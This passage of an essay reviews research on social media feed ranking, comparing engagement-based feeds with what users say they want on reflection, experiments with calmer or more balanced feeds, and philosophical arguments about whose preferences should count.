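On this evidence, readers who say what they want get a feed that is calmer but less balanced in viewpoint. But they had little chance to ask for anything else, because most of the tweets in the pool weren't political, and a left-leaning reader judged, on average, less than one right-leaning political tweet. Many of the opposing tweets were probably hostile too. Roughly 10% of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed attacked the reader's side, and about 17% came from the other side. If nearly all the attacks came from opponents, more than half of opponents' political tweets were hostile. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that readers might welcome respectful tweets from the other side, which may have been scarce in such a small pool.

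Readers who rate tweets one at a time also cannot ask for a mix. Someone who wants a fifth of her political tweets to come from the other side can only accept or reject each tweet.

The variant in the last column subtracts half a point from the score of any hostile tweet. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted still scores 0.5, above one she felt indifferent about, so the penalty mostly decides between tweets she rated equally. Such ties were common, because a typical reader wanted about 11 of the 17 or 18 different tweets she saw, and the feed had only ten places. The penalty halved the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents, to 17%, and the feed no longer favoured her own side more than the original feeds did. Her average rating of the tweets in the feed stayed at about 0.9 out of 1.

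This suggests that a platform could remove much of the hostility without showing people content they want less. But the three-point scale can't distinguish loving a tweet from mildly liking it, so the average would not show whether readers loved the hostile tweets and only mildly liked their replacements.

### Choosing for somebody else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia gave people a more varied set of posts. They first surveyed young American adults. Each person had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as usual, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind an ideal feed should contain. To qualify for the next stage, people had to have engaged with low-quality news while giving that kind of post one coin or none. The study turned away only four people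 for showing no such gap. But this test was easy to pass, because anyone who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would give most of them one coin, and could then qualify by clicking on a low-quality news post.

Twenty of those who qualified, aged 19 to 24, took part in an hour-long interview. Each picked one of three fictional personas: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. Participants described the values that should guide their persona's feed, then ranked or discarded fifteen real Facebook posts. Finally, the researchers showed them the same posts ordered by their engagement on Facebook.

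The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked order less than random orderings did, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, so participants were actively moving popular posts down. They put more trustworthy sources at the top, and their feeds mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement-ranked feed, which was mixed because the researchers had chosen posts from both sides. Participants could have removed the other side's posts, but on average they didn't. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get a constant stream of one kind of content.

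Participants nevertheless described the engagement-ranked feed as one-sided, although by the researchers' measure it was about as mixed as their own feeds. One called it a "war zone". They may have been judging it by its first few posts, or they may have mistaken hostility for bias. If people use "balanced" partly to mean "calm", their answers to a survey question about whether they want balanced news will overstate how much they want opposing views.

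Using personas may also have changed the answer. Kim and colleagues chose the method partly because people feel less pressure to sound respectable when they aren't describing themselves. But participants were then deciding what someone else ought to read, and they never had to read it themselves. One participant wanted the persona to see opposing views so as "not to be stuck in a preconception" that their own side could do no wrong. That is a sensible wish for someone else, but people don't always want for themselves what they recommend to others. The persona descriptions also supplied part of the answer, since the free thinker was described as open to dialogue across political lines. A study could test the effect of personas by randomly assigning people to build a feed from the same posts either for a persona or for themselves, and having the second group use their feeds for a week.

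Four participants produced something close to the engagement order. Two of them were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. People like the last two may assemble a feed that doesn't match what they want on reflection, even when nothing tempts them.

### Groups that aren't political

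Ratings had the opposite effect on in-group content in a study that defined groups by race and religion. In *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), interviewers watched 662 Americans scroll through Facebook over a video call. The users rated those of the first sixty posts in their News Feed that came from people, on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted). The interviewers noted each poster's apparent race.

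Among posts that a user rated equally, the feed placed those by people of the user's own race about 1.2 places higher. A similar study of 200 people in India found a difference of 1.1 places between Hindus' and Muslims' posts, again favoring the user's own group. For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts the user rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the ten the user had interacted with. Ranking by stated preference would therefore have reduced the in-group's share on Facebook, although it increased the in-group's share on Twitter.

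Agan and colleagues attribute the bias to haste. Facebook's friend suggestions, which rely on choices that users say they make more carefully, showed no detectable bias. In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose among films recommended by strangers whose names signalled their race and gender. People favoured recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and by 1.4 points when not. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either condition, so the evidence that haste causes the bias is suggestive at best.

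Milli and colleagues propose that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference and not only a reflex. The two results are compatible if people, on reflection, consider race a bad reason to skip a friend's post but politics a good reason to skip a stranger's. Familiarity may also matter, since the Facebook posts came largely from friends, while 43% of the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. The Facebook study also provides little evidence about balance in viewpoint, because a friend of another race may share all of a user's opinions.

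### News without a point of view

A feed can balance viewpoints by alternating between opposing sides or by showing items that don't take a side. Surveys suggest that people want items that don't take a side much more than they want alternation. The Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* reports that, across 48 markets in 2026, 45% of respondents preferred news sources without a particular point of view, 22% preferred sources that share their own, and 15% preferred sources that challenge it.

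These preferences have changed little since 2020, despite the growth of social media. The clearest change is that more people are unsure. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Rasmus Nielsen, who wrote the chapter, says the share who answered "don't know" rose from just under 14% to 19%. In seven of the markets, which Nielsen says include Nigeria and Mexico, the largest group instead prefers news that shares its point of view.

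The survey also asked what kind of news other people should mainly get, and the overall answers were almost the same. That makes the persona study a little more credible as evidence of what people want for themselves. But the second question came right after the first, and the Reuters Institute notes that respondents may have wanted to look consistent.

People can also answer such a question without having to act on their answer, and a loyal viewer of a partisan channel may sincerely regard it as neutral. Even so, the survey suggests how ranking by engagement could mislead a platform. People who prefer news that agrees with them share, comment and check the news more often than others. A system that learns from the combined behaviour of all its users would therefore get more data from them than from the larger group that wants neutral reporting.

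Behaviour is also a poor guide to whether people welcome disagreement. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes an online experiment in which participants saw posts with supportive comments, opposing comments or none. Both kinds of comment increased the time people spent on the posts, by up to 43%, so a platform that recorded only viewing time would have counted the opposing comments as a success with everyone. Yet those comments left Democrats angrier and less curious than they left Republicans. In a companion experiment on Facebook, the posts drew the least engagement in conservative areas, so the opposing comments may have been closer to what Republicans already thought.

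### Light and serious

There is less evidence about the mix of light and serious material, and people's answers seem to depend on whose feed they have in mind. Nine of the twenty participants in the persona study said that a feed should be informative, and five said it should be entertaining. One pointed out that ranking by engagement had put the informative posts at the bottom. The Americans whom Rathje and colleagues surveyed wanted educational content to spread, but they, like the participants in the persona study, were describing what other people should see.

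When Twitter users rated tweets for their own feeds, the largest change was that the feeds made them happier. Tweets that make people happy aren't necessarily light, but this is little evidence that people want policy explainers. The DVD customers queued up documentaries and then kept them longer than action films, which showed a similar, small difference between what people plan to watch later and what they want to watch that night.

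None of these studies let people choose how much of their feed each topic would fill. The persona study used only posts about news, science and politics, so nobody could have asked for a third of the feed to be about cookery. Researchers could ask people to divide a fixed number of posts among topics, show them the resulting feed for a few days, and let them revise the division. If people kept reducing the share of serious material, their first choice probably reflected what they aspired to view more than what they wanted to view.

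### Unwelcome views or unwelcome hostility?

Two explanations fit most of the results on viewpoint. On reflection, people may want calmer content but have no particular wish to hear from the other side. Or they may be willing to hear from the other side and reject only the hostile versions that feeds now show them.

In favour of the first, few people tell the Reuters Institute that they want news that challenges them, and ranking tweets by Twitter users' own ratings reduced the share from the other political side. The users' ratings kept nearly all the attacks on their opponents, which suggests that they cared more about who was being attacked than about the hostility itself. If so, even their preference for a calmer tone is partly a preference for their own side.

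In the persona study, participants had ordinary reports from both sides and kept them, which gives the second explanation some support. One objected to posts that were "throwing insults back and forth". Ranking by engagement could also plausibly make civil disagreement scarce. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents were particularly likely to attract comments and angry reactions, so a ranking that rewards those responses will tend to pick the harshest version of each side. In a University of Cambridge write-up of the research, Sander van der Linden warns that people who follow a diverse range of accounts meet "waves of negativity" about their own group.

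The evidence for the first explanation comes from more people, while the persona study is small and its participants were choosing for someone else. But hardly any of the Twitter users had a civil opposing tweet to accept or reject, so their ratings are weaker evidence against the second explanation than they seem. Milli and colleagues' public data could give a provisional answer by showing how often readers wanted the opposing tweets that they didn't consider hostile.

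A proper test would vary viewpoint and tone separately. Researchers would take arguments from each side and write a civil and a hostile version of each, with the same claims and no author's name. Readers would see a random selection and, a day later, say for each post whether they wanted others like it in next week's feed. Suppose they wanted 70% of the civil posts from their own side, 60% of the hostile ones, and 30% of the hostile posts from the other side. Wanting only 35% of the other side's civil posts would mean they disliked the viewpoint, while wanting 65% would mean they disliked the hostility.

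The experiment should include a neutral report on each subject, because readers might prefer that to either side's argument. It should end by asking readers to choose between whole feeds with different shares of civil opposing posts, because a reader might reject most such posts one at a time and still choose the feed in which one post in five opposes her view.

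## What happens when people live with a different feed?

A reader who picks a calm, mixed feed in a test might be bored with it by the second week, or might stop missing what it leaves out. Several teams have changed people's feeds for between a week and six months. Most were interested in politics, so they recorded how participants felt about the other party and how much they used the service, but few asked whether participants liked the feed.

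### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters were already using the engagement-ranked For You feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This let them measure the effects of turning the ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed and of turning it off for people who had been using For You.

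The table shows the effect of each switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they had.

| | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
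| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Turning the ranking on increased engagement and moved opinions on current issues to the right. Turning it off had no statistically significant effects, although the group used to test this was three times as large.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among those who had the ranking turned on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Many of the newly followed accounts belonged to political activists, and people keep seeing the accounts they follow after they turn the ranking off. The researchers checked this by comparing what each group would see in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the ranking. The survey audits of X used the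 chronological feed as their baseline, so they may have missed part of the ranking's effect.

The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than other users. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to its content. Randomly assigning a feed to people opening their first account would avoid this problem.

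The study measured happiness and life satisfaction, which did not change significantly, but not whether people wanted the posts they saw, so the extra engagement could have been welcome or unwelcome. The ranking also shifted feeds from news toward entertainment. Entertainment accounts supplied 42% of posts in the chronological feed and 52% in the engagement-ranked one, while the share from news outlets fell from 27% to 11%. People who wanted a break from the news may have welcomed this change.

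### Why a shift is not yet a strategy

The new follows are good evidence that people's preferences shifted, since random assignment to a feed changed which accounts they chose to follow. They don't show whether X's algorithm favoured conservative posts because the shift made people easier to engage.

X's published formula has no term for how reading a post might change the viewer. Conservative posts could have ranked highly because they drew more likes and replies at the time, or because the company preferred them. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. In either case, the change in opinion would be a side effect, unless long tests comparing versions of the ranking had selected for it.

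The extra engagement in the table doesn't show whether the shift made people easier to engage, because it may come from the feed itself rather than from a change in the people reading it. A follow-up could test this by giving both groups the same feed after the seven weeks. If the people who had the ranking then engaged more with the same posts, the shift would have benefited the platform.

### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

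Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election, found no effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the researchers moved users to a chronological feed. They spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers took 23,377 Facebook users and cut what they saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. Reducing reshared posts made no difference to attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

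Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the chronological-feed experiment found no effect because it only turned an algorithm off. Turning the algorithm off did not change their own participants' opinions either. This explanation works less well for the experiment on like-minded sources, which reduced what people saw from those sources whether or not they still followed them. A simpler explanation for that result is that political information and news made up only a small fraction of what users saw from those sources, so the change affected little of their political reading.

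Another possibility is that the hostility of posts matters, rather than the source or order that these experiments changed. Piccardi and colleagues tested this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) by moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X feeds. Ten days of this changed feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But the Facebook experiment also reduced uncivil language and found no such change, so the effect depends on either the kind of hostility or the platform.

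The Meta result most relevant to exploitation is the fall in time spent, which shows that the ranking kept people on the platforms longer. As in the two-selves model, they might have stayed because they found more posts worth reading or because they found it harder to stop.

### Five other ways to rank

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives other than a chronological feed, three of which came from a competition among researchers. They recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. A browser extension altered the feeds of a randomly chosen majority from the autumn of 2024 until early 2025, which included the presidential election.

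| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied party stereotypes, alternating between liberal and conservative ones |
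| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable outlets, drawing a quarter from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right |

Together, the five rankers reduced an index of partisan animosity by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party's voters and towards the other party's shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it has typically grown in two and a half years. The effect was in the same direction for every ranker, but only Add News and the ranker that moved toxic posts down had significant effects individually.

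The Add News feed changed people's attitudes, although it was not rewarded for doing so. Its designers wanted people to know more about current events. It selected stories similar to what the platform had recently shown each person and did not adapt to how people responded. Participants' knowledge of the news did not measurably improve, but their animosity fell by 0.044 standard deviations.

Stray and colleagues also came closer than the X experiment to measuring satisfaction. They asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Overall, answers worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), the two rankers that most deliberately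 mixed material from left and right. The ranker that moved toxic posts down produced no significant decline.

That pattern agrees with the survey evidence that people want a calmer tone more than they want opposing views, but the support is weak because the effects are tiny and the questions were not about what people wanted. A reader can be glad to have learned about a flood and still say the report affected her negatively. Participants may also have disliked getting posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also added such posts and Stray and colleagues do not name Diverse Approval as a source of the decline. Asking participants at the end whether they would keep the feed would have given better evidence of what they wanted.

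### Is exploitation the price of popularity?

One defence of ranking by engagement is that companies have little choice. If people come for posts they later regret viewing, a company that stopped showing those posts would lose its audience to one that still did. On this view, people would spend less time on any feed that was better for them.

On average, the five rankers reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Only Diverse Approval reduced time on X. The other four, which weren't designed to hold attention, appear to have held it slightly better than X's own ranking did. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes benefit society without losing business.

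This weakens the defence less than it might seem to, because a company may not consider 22 seconds small. For someone who spends 20 minutes a day on Facebook, it is almost 2%, whereas Kuaishou considered a gain of 0.131% in watch time highly significant. The rankers also left most of each feed unchanged, so we can't tell from them how much engagement a platform would lose by removing everything that viewers would reject. And Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment as evidence that toxic content increases engagement.

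The argument itself also has a gap, because a change to the feed with little downside counts against the defence only if it reduces exploitation. Nobody asked these participants about the posts they had engaged with, so r(π), the rejected share of those posts, may have fallen, or the rankers may have replaced one set of welcome posts with another.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a simulation that suggests how much a platform could improve its feeds without losing engagement. Simple interventions such as a chronological feed reduced engagement. The researchers then adjusted several ranking settings at once and found a combination that increased engagement while spreading users' attention more widely and making their feeds less segregated. Part of the gain came from giving less prominence to very active accounts and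 more to accounts each user already had a strong relationship with. But the improvements in diversity and segregation were only about a tenth as large as those from the chronological feed.

### A less extreme feed on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues had more control than the other teams because Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, and another imitated the engagement ranking of the big platforms. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*.

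Despite its name, the third feed did not select for a range of political views, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), which describes the aim as making the feed more representative of what people on the network post. It is therefore the closest field test of balance in tone. The two accounts disagree about how the feed worked, since Kellogg Insight also reports that the ranking did not moderate content. The difference matters because a ranking that penalises toxic posts is bound to show fewer of them, whereas if the ranking only showed fewer posts from the most prolific users, a drop in toxicity would show where the toxicity comes from.

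Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-ranked feed. After the election, people with the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed did.

This experiment offers the best evidence of the group about satisfaction, because people judged the service after using the feed for weeks. It fits the claim that ranking by engagement serves people worse than a calmer alternative. However, Northwestern University reports the advantage only for the weeks after the election, when political posts may have been especially unwelcome, and Bluesky's users lean left. Enjoyment also isn't the same as a reflective preference, since someone might enjoy a calmer feed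 and still think she ought to be following the political debate.

Surprisingly, people with the engagement ranking did not post, like or share significantly more than the others. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic or outraged posts. According to Kellogg Insight, these posts spread because small groups do most of the posting and reacting, and the algorithm treats their reactions as a sign that everyone would be interested.

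If that is right, the main fault of this ranking was that it showed Bluesky users heated posts because other people had reacted to them. This differs from exploiting the gap, as in the earlier examples, where the viewer gets heated clips because she finishes them herself. A system that predicted each person's own behaviour more accurately would make the Bluesky ranking's mistake less often, but it could be better at finding the clips that viewer can't resist.

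### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that removing hostile posts left people worse off, even if they say they don't want to see them. The study used a browser extension that scored posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit, and hid those that at least a third of human raters would probably call toxic. Hidden posts left no gap in the feed. In the control group, the extension either hid nothing or hid a similar amount at random. Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the treated group saw.

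After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher among the treated participants. The share with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the cause was probably the loss of toxic posts rather than the disruption. The results were similar during the 2024 election campaign and outside it, and symptoms were still higher after twelve weeks.

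The researchers attribute the harm to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Readers also learn what a friend cares about from the friend's furious post, and they see from a quarrel in the comments that other people are there. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics more than friendships. Of the toxic political posts that the extension hid, most of those with a clear leaning came from the reader's own side.

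So a reader could sincerely reject each hostile post and still miss what she learned from them together. Surveys about individual posts can't detect this, which is a reason to have people live with a feed before concluding that they want it. It doesn't follow that a feed full of toxic posts serves people well. The treated participants didn't know what the extension was hiding, so they couldn't ask a friend what the argument was about. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them, or moderating posts by friends more lightly than those by influencers.

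The finding also needs to be replicated. The analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although similar proportions dropped out of each group. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through the study, so that result is based on fewer people. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a larger sample, but they used a different questionnaire, and their ranker moved toxic posts down without removing them. The toxicity study did not analyse engagement or ask participants which feed they preferred. Treated participants were no more likely than others to report that their experience of social media had changed, so many might not have had a preference.

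### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In these experiments, the researchers changed what people saw while each platform's own recommender kept running in the background. The recommender could have learned from participants' changed behaviour and begun to serve them different posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues looked for this and found no clear change in how much toxic content the platforms tried to show. On another platform, the recommender seems to have learned a great deal from a much smaller intervention.

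In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video services. In the spring of 2022, the company had 28 celebrities record clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, it raised these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The increase stopped once a viewer had been served one reminder. During the campaign week, late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

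Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been underestimating how much some viewers liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The reminder to go to bed put a celebrity video in their feeds. When they watched it, that became training data on what would keep them up watching, and the recommender went on to serve more celebrity content.

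The effect seems implausibly large at first. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If nobody else changed their behaviour, the additional viewers who received one must each have added late-night time equal to about 90% of the average user's. They were already awake and watching, so their late-night time was probably well above average to begin with, but the increase is still large for one short clip. A change in the rest of the feed could explain it more easily than the clip alone.

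These results don't show whether the viewers always liked celebrity videos, as Luo and colleagues believe, or came to like them after watching the first few. A single boosted clip seems unlikely to have changed many people's tastes, but weeks of follow-up recommendations might have.

The study recorded what the service showed and how long people watched, but not whether they were glad to have stayed up, so it cannot establish whether this was exploitation. The recommender served viewers better if they had simply found something they liked, but it worked more effectively against their wishes if they agreed with the celebrities that they ought to be asleep. A short survey the next afternoon, when they were feeling the lack of sleep, could have distinguished the two cases. The result also complicates using break reminders to detect clips with a strong pull, because a charming enough reminder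 can itself keep people watching.

### When only a few people change feeds

All these studies except the simulation changed feeds for only a fraction of users, so creators had almost no reason to post differently.

Suppose a creator of heated clips has a million viewers, ten of whom are in an experiment with a calmer feed. If she disappears from all ten feeds, she loses 0.001% of her audience and won't notice. If the platform gave everyone the calmer feed, she might lose most of her audience. She could then move to another service. She could also make calmer clips, which would make the feed better than the experiment suggested, because there would be more good calm clips to choose from. Or she could learn to write insults that the classifier misses, which would make the feed worse than the experiment suggested.

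Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to grow if a whole platform makes the change. They argue that politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post more constructively, and cite experiments in which less polarised users also liked and shared less polarising content. They add that their extension could not reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These expectations are reasonable, but a platform-wide change would also give creators a much stronger motive to game the ranking than they had during the experiment.

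The same problem affects experiments that turn a ranking off. A participant with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have spent years learning which posts engagement ranking promotes. If those people have made their posts angrier to reach a larger audience, she sees the angrier posts in either feed, so comparing the feeds doesn't measure that change. Engagement ranking could then have a large effect on a network even where switching one person's feed has no detectable effect.

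To measure these responses, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities at once. It could pick several dozen small countries or language groups in which most people watch local creators, and randomly give half of them a calmer ranking for a year. Researchers would track what creators post as well as what viewers see, and regularly ask viewers about items they had finished. They would also need to record viewers' use of rival services, because the calmer platform would look better than it is if viewers left for a more gripping feed elsewhere.

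## Why should the reflective preference count for more than the choice?

Suppose a year-long trial of that kind found that viewers with the calmer ranking approved of more of what they finished. The company could still point out that the same people had opened the old feed every day for years, and ask why a survey answer should count for more than thousands of choices. The measure of exploitation, r(π), already gives priority to the reflective preference, because it counts a clip against the service whenever the viewer would reject it on reflection, even though she chose to finish it.

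### The case for reflection

One reason to side with reflection comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on desires about desires, which Sider summarises in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a wish that a certain desire be one's will.

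A viewer can want to watch the next heated clip but wish she acted on a different desire. If she watches anyway, she is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who, according to Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt, lacks freedom because his will is not the one he wants. Another viewer with an identical log might not care which desire she acts on. Frankfurt calls such a person a wanton. She has no inner conflict for a service to exploit, however long she watches.

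The company might reply that the unwilling viewer is still responsible for what she watches. The philosopher Scanlon separates that question from whether a desire is fully a person's own, so she could be responsible for watching without identifying with the desire to watch. But her second-order volition, her wish not to act on that desire, is also only a desire, so we still need a reason to give it more authority.

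Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. People who complain about online outrage and still engage with it may underestimate its cumulative cost, have no good alternative, or give in to impulse. Each of these is a flaw in the conditions under which they choose, so a critic can discount the choice without claiming that reflection is a higher faculty. Each also suggests a test. For example, if a viewer switches to calm clips as soon as the feed offers some good ones, her earlier choices reflected only what was available.

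A third argument comes from the debate about nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes people better off as judged by themselves. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) finds this test easy to apply when people have a clear goal, like a forgetful heart patient who is glad of text reminders to take his medicine, or when they admit to a self-control problem, like a smoker who quits because of the graphic warnings on the packet. The test is hard to apply to people like Mary, who is content with the cheap health plan she was enrolled in by default but would have been just as content with an expensive one.

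Many viewers may be like Mary, equally happy after a month with either of two feeds. For them, the test rules out only the feeds they would dislike. To choose among the rest, Sunstein suggests enquiring directly into people's welfare, or looking at what informed people pick when they must choose actively.

### When her choices disagree

Some economists would prefer not to look behind people's choices. Bernheim, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that inferring well-being from behaviour or measuring it directly raises serious conceptual difficulties. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, therefore define welfare by choice alone. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available.

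Suppose a viewer chooses between pairs of clips, some to watch tonight and some for next week.

| Options | Choice for tonight | Choice for next week |
|---|---|---|
| Heated or calm | Heated | Calm |
| Heated or clickbait | Heated | Heated |
| Calm or clickbait | Calm | Calm |

By this criterion, heated and calm clips are both better for her than clickbait, but the criterion doesn't rank them against each other, because she has chosen each over the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, so an analyst could set aside tonight's choice if independent evidence showed that she had misunderstood the options, for instance because the heated clip's title promised a debate. Calm clips would then rank higher. Her regret wouldn't be enough to set the choice aside, because the dispute is about whether regret should outrank it.

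This is a serious obstacle to showing, from survey answers alone, that a service exploits its viewers. But the company can't use the criterion in its own defence either, because it gives a click no more authority than a choice made in advance. Much of the best evidence for reflective preferences consists of choices. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study gave up money to keep limits on their own screen time, and a criterion that respects choice has to count that choice too.

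### No inner agent to consult

A more radical objection is that there is no underlying preference for reflection to discover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the common practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. They call this preference purification, and object that it assumes a rational agent with settled preferences inside an error-prone psychological shell without explaining how that agent thinks. The same criticism can be made of Kleinberg and colleagues' thoughtful self.

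In a reply to Sunstein, Sugden uses the example of Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses its benefits. Shortly before surgery, he reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. He makes no error of reasoning either time. His judgement depends on what he is attending to, so it cannot settle which context he should decide in. A viewer might likewise reject heated clips when a researcher asks how she spends her time, but approve of them when asked about keeping up with politics.

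The best reply looks for judgements that hold across contexts instead of assuming an inner rational agent. Sugden accepts that the test works for people whose preferences don't depend on context, and for people who acknowledge a continuing struggle with temptation. If a viewer rejects the same clip at night, in the morning and under both wordings of the question, we can take her rejection seriously without imagining a rational self inside her.

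The claim of exploitation also concerns a change in r(π), which can be less sensitive to context than its level. Suppose viewers reject 10% of what they finish when asked at night and 35% when asked in the morning. After the service puts more weight on engagement, the figures rise to 30% and 55%. Researchers could disagree about which time of day gives the more accurate answer and still agree that the share rose by 20 points. But if only the morning figure rose, the verdict would depend entirely on which judgement counts, and Sugden's objection would apply in full.

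### Ideals people don't live by

A survey may also record what people think they ought to want. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that it was very easy to say yes, because the question covered every part of life and any problem "large or small". The question also began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge.

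People may also approve of nudges mainly for others. Sunstein cites majority support in several countries for nudges towards healthy living, but Sugden suggests that some of these supporters accept the minor burden of being nudged in order to improve everyone else. Evidence is mixed on whether people answer differently when asked about nudges for themselves.

Sugden would rather count how many people choose to use tools for restraining themselves. He cites a news report about a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose customers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. This figure is hard to interpret because most customers may not have had a problem. Those who did may not have known about the button, or may have been too tempted by gambling to press it. The 78% of participants who used Allcott and colleagues' limits had an app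 at hand and guidance on setting it up.

Even so, failing to live by an ideal doesn't show that it is insincere. If an ideal counted only when people followed it, nobody could be weak-willed, and a smoker who has tried to quit five times would simply prefer smoking. An ideal is sincere if the viewer wants to live by it and doesn't just like to profess it. Her willingness to give something up for it is better evidence of this than her answer to a survey, but it is still imperfect, because she may have to make that sacrifice just when she is tempted.

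### Who may overrule her?

Thoma (2020) credits orthodox welfare economics with humility about what is in other people's interests. Putting a viewer's reflective preference above her choice seems to abandon that humility, particularly if a company or regulator decides what she would want on reflection. Sunstein treats welfare as the real goal and people's own judgements as good but imperfect evidence of it. Sugden warns that an expert could then claim to have better evidence about a person's welfare than she has.

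Sunstein accepts that nudges are paternalistic, but only about how people reach their goals. A satnav is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but she enters the destination. *Misconceptions about nudges* adds that nudges leave people free to choose, and that warnings and labels can make them better at choosing. Sugden replies that if every guide or expert a person chooses to use is paternalistic, the word loses any useful meaning.

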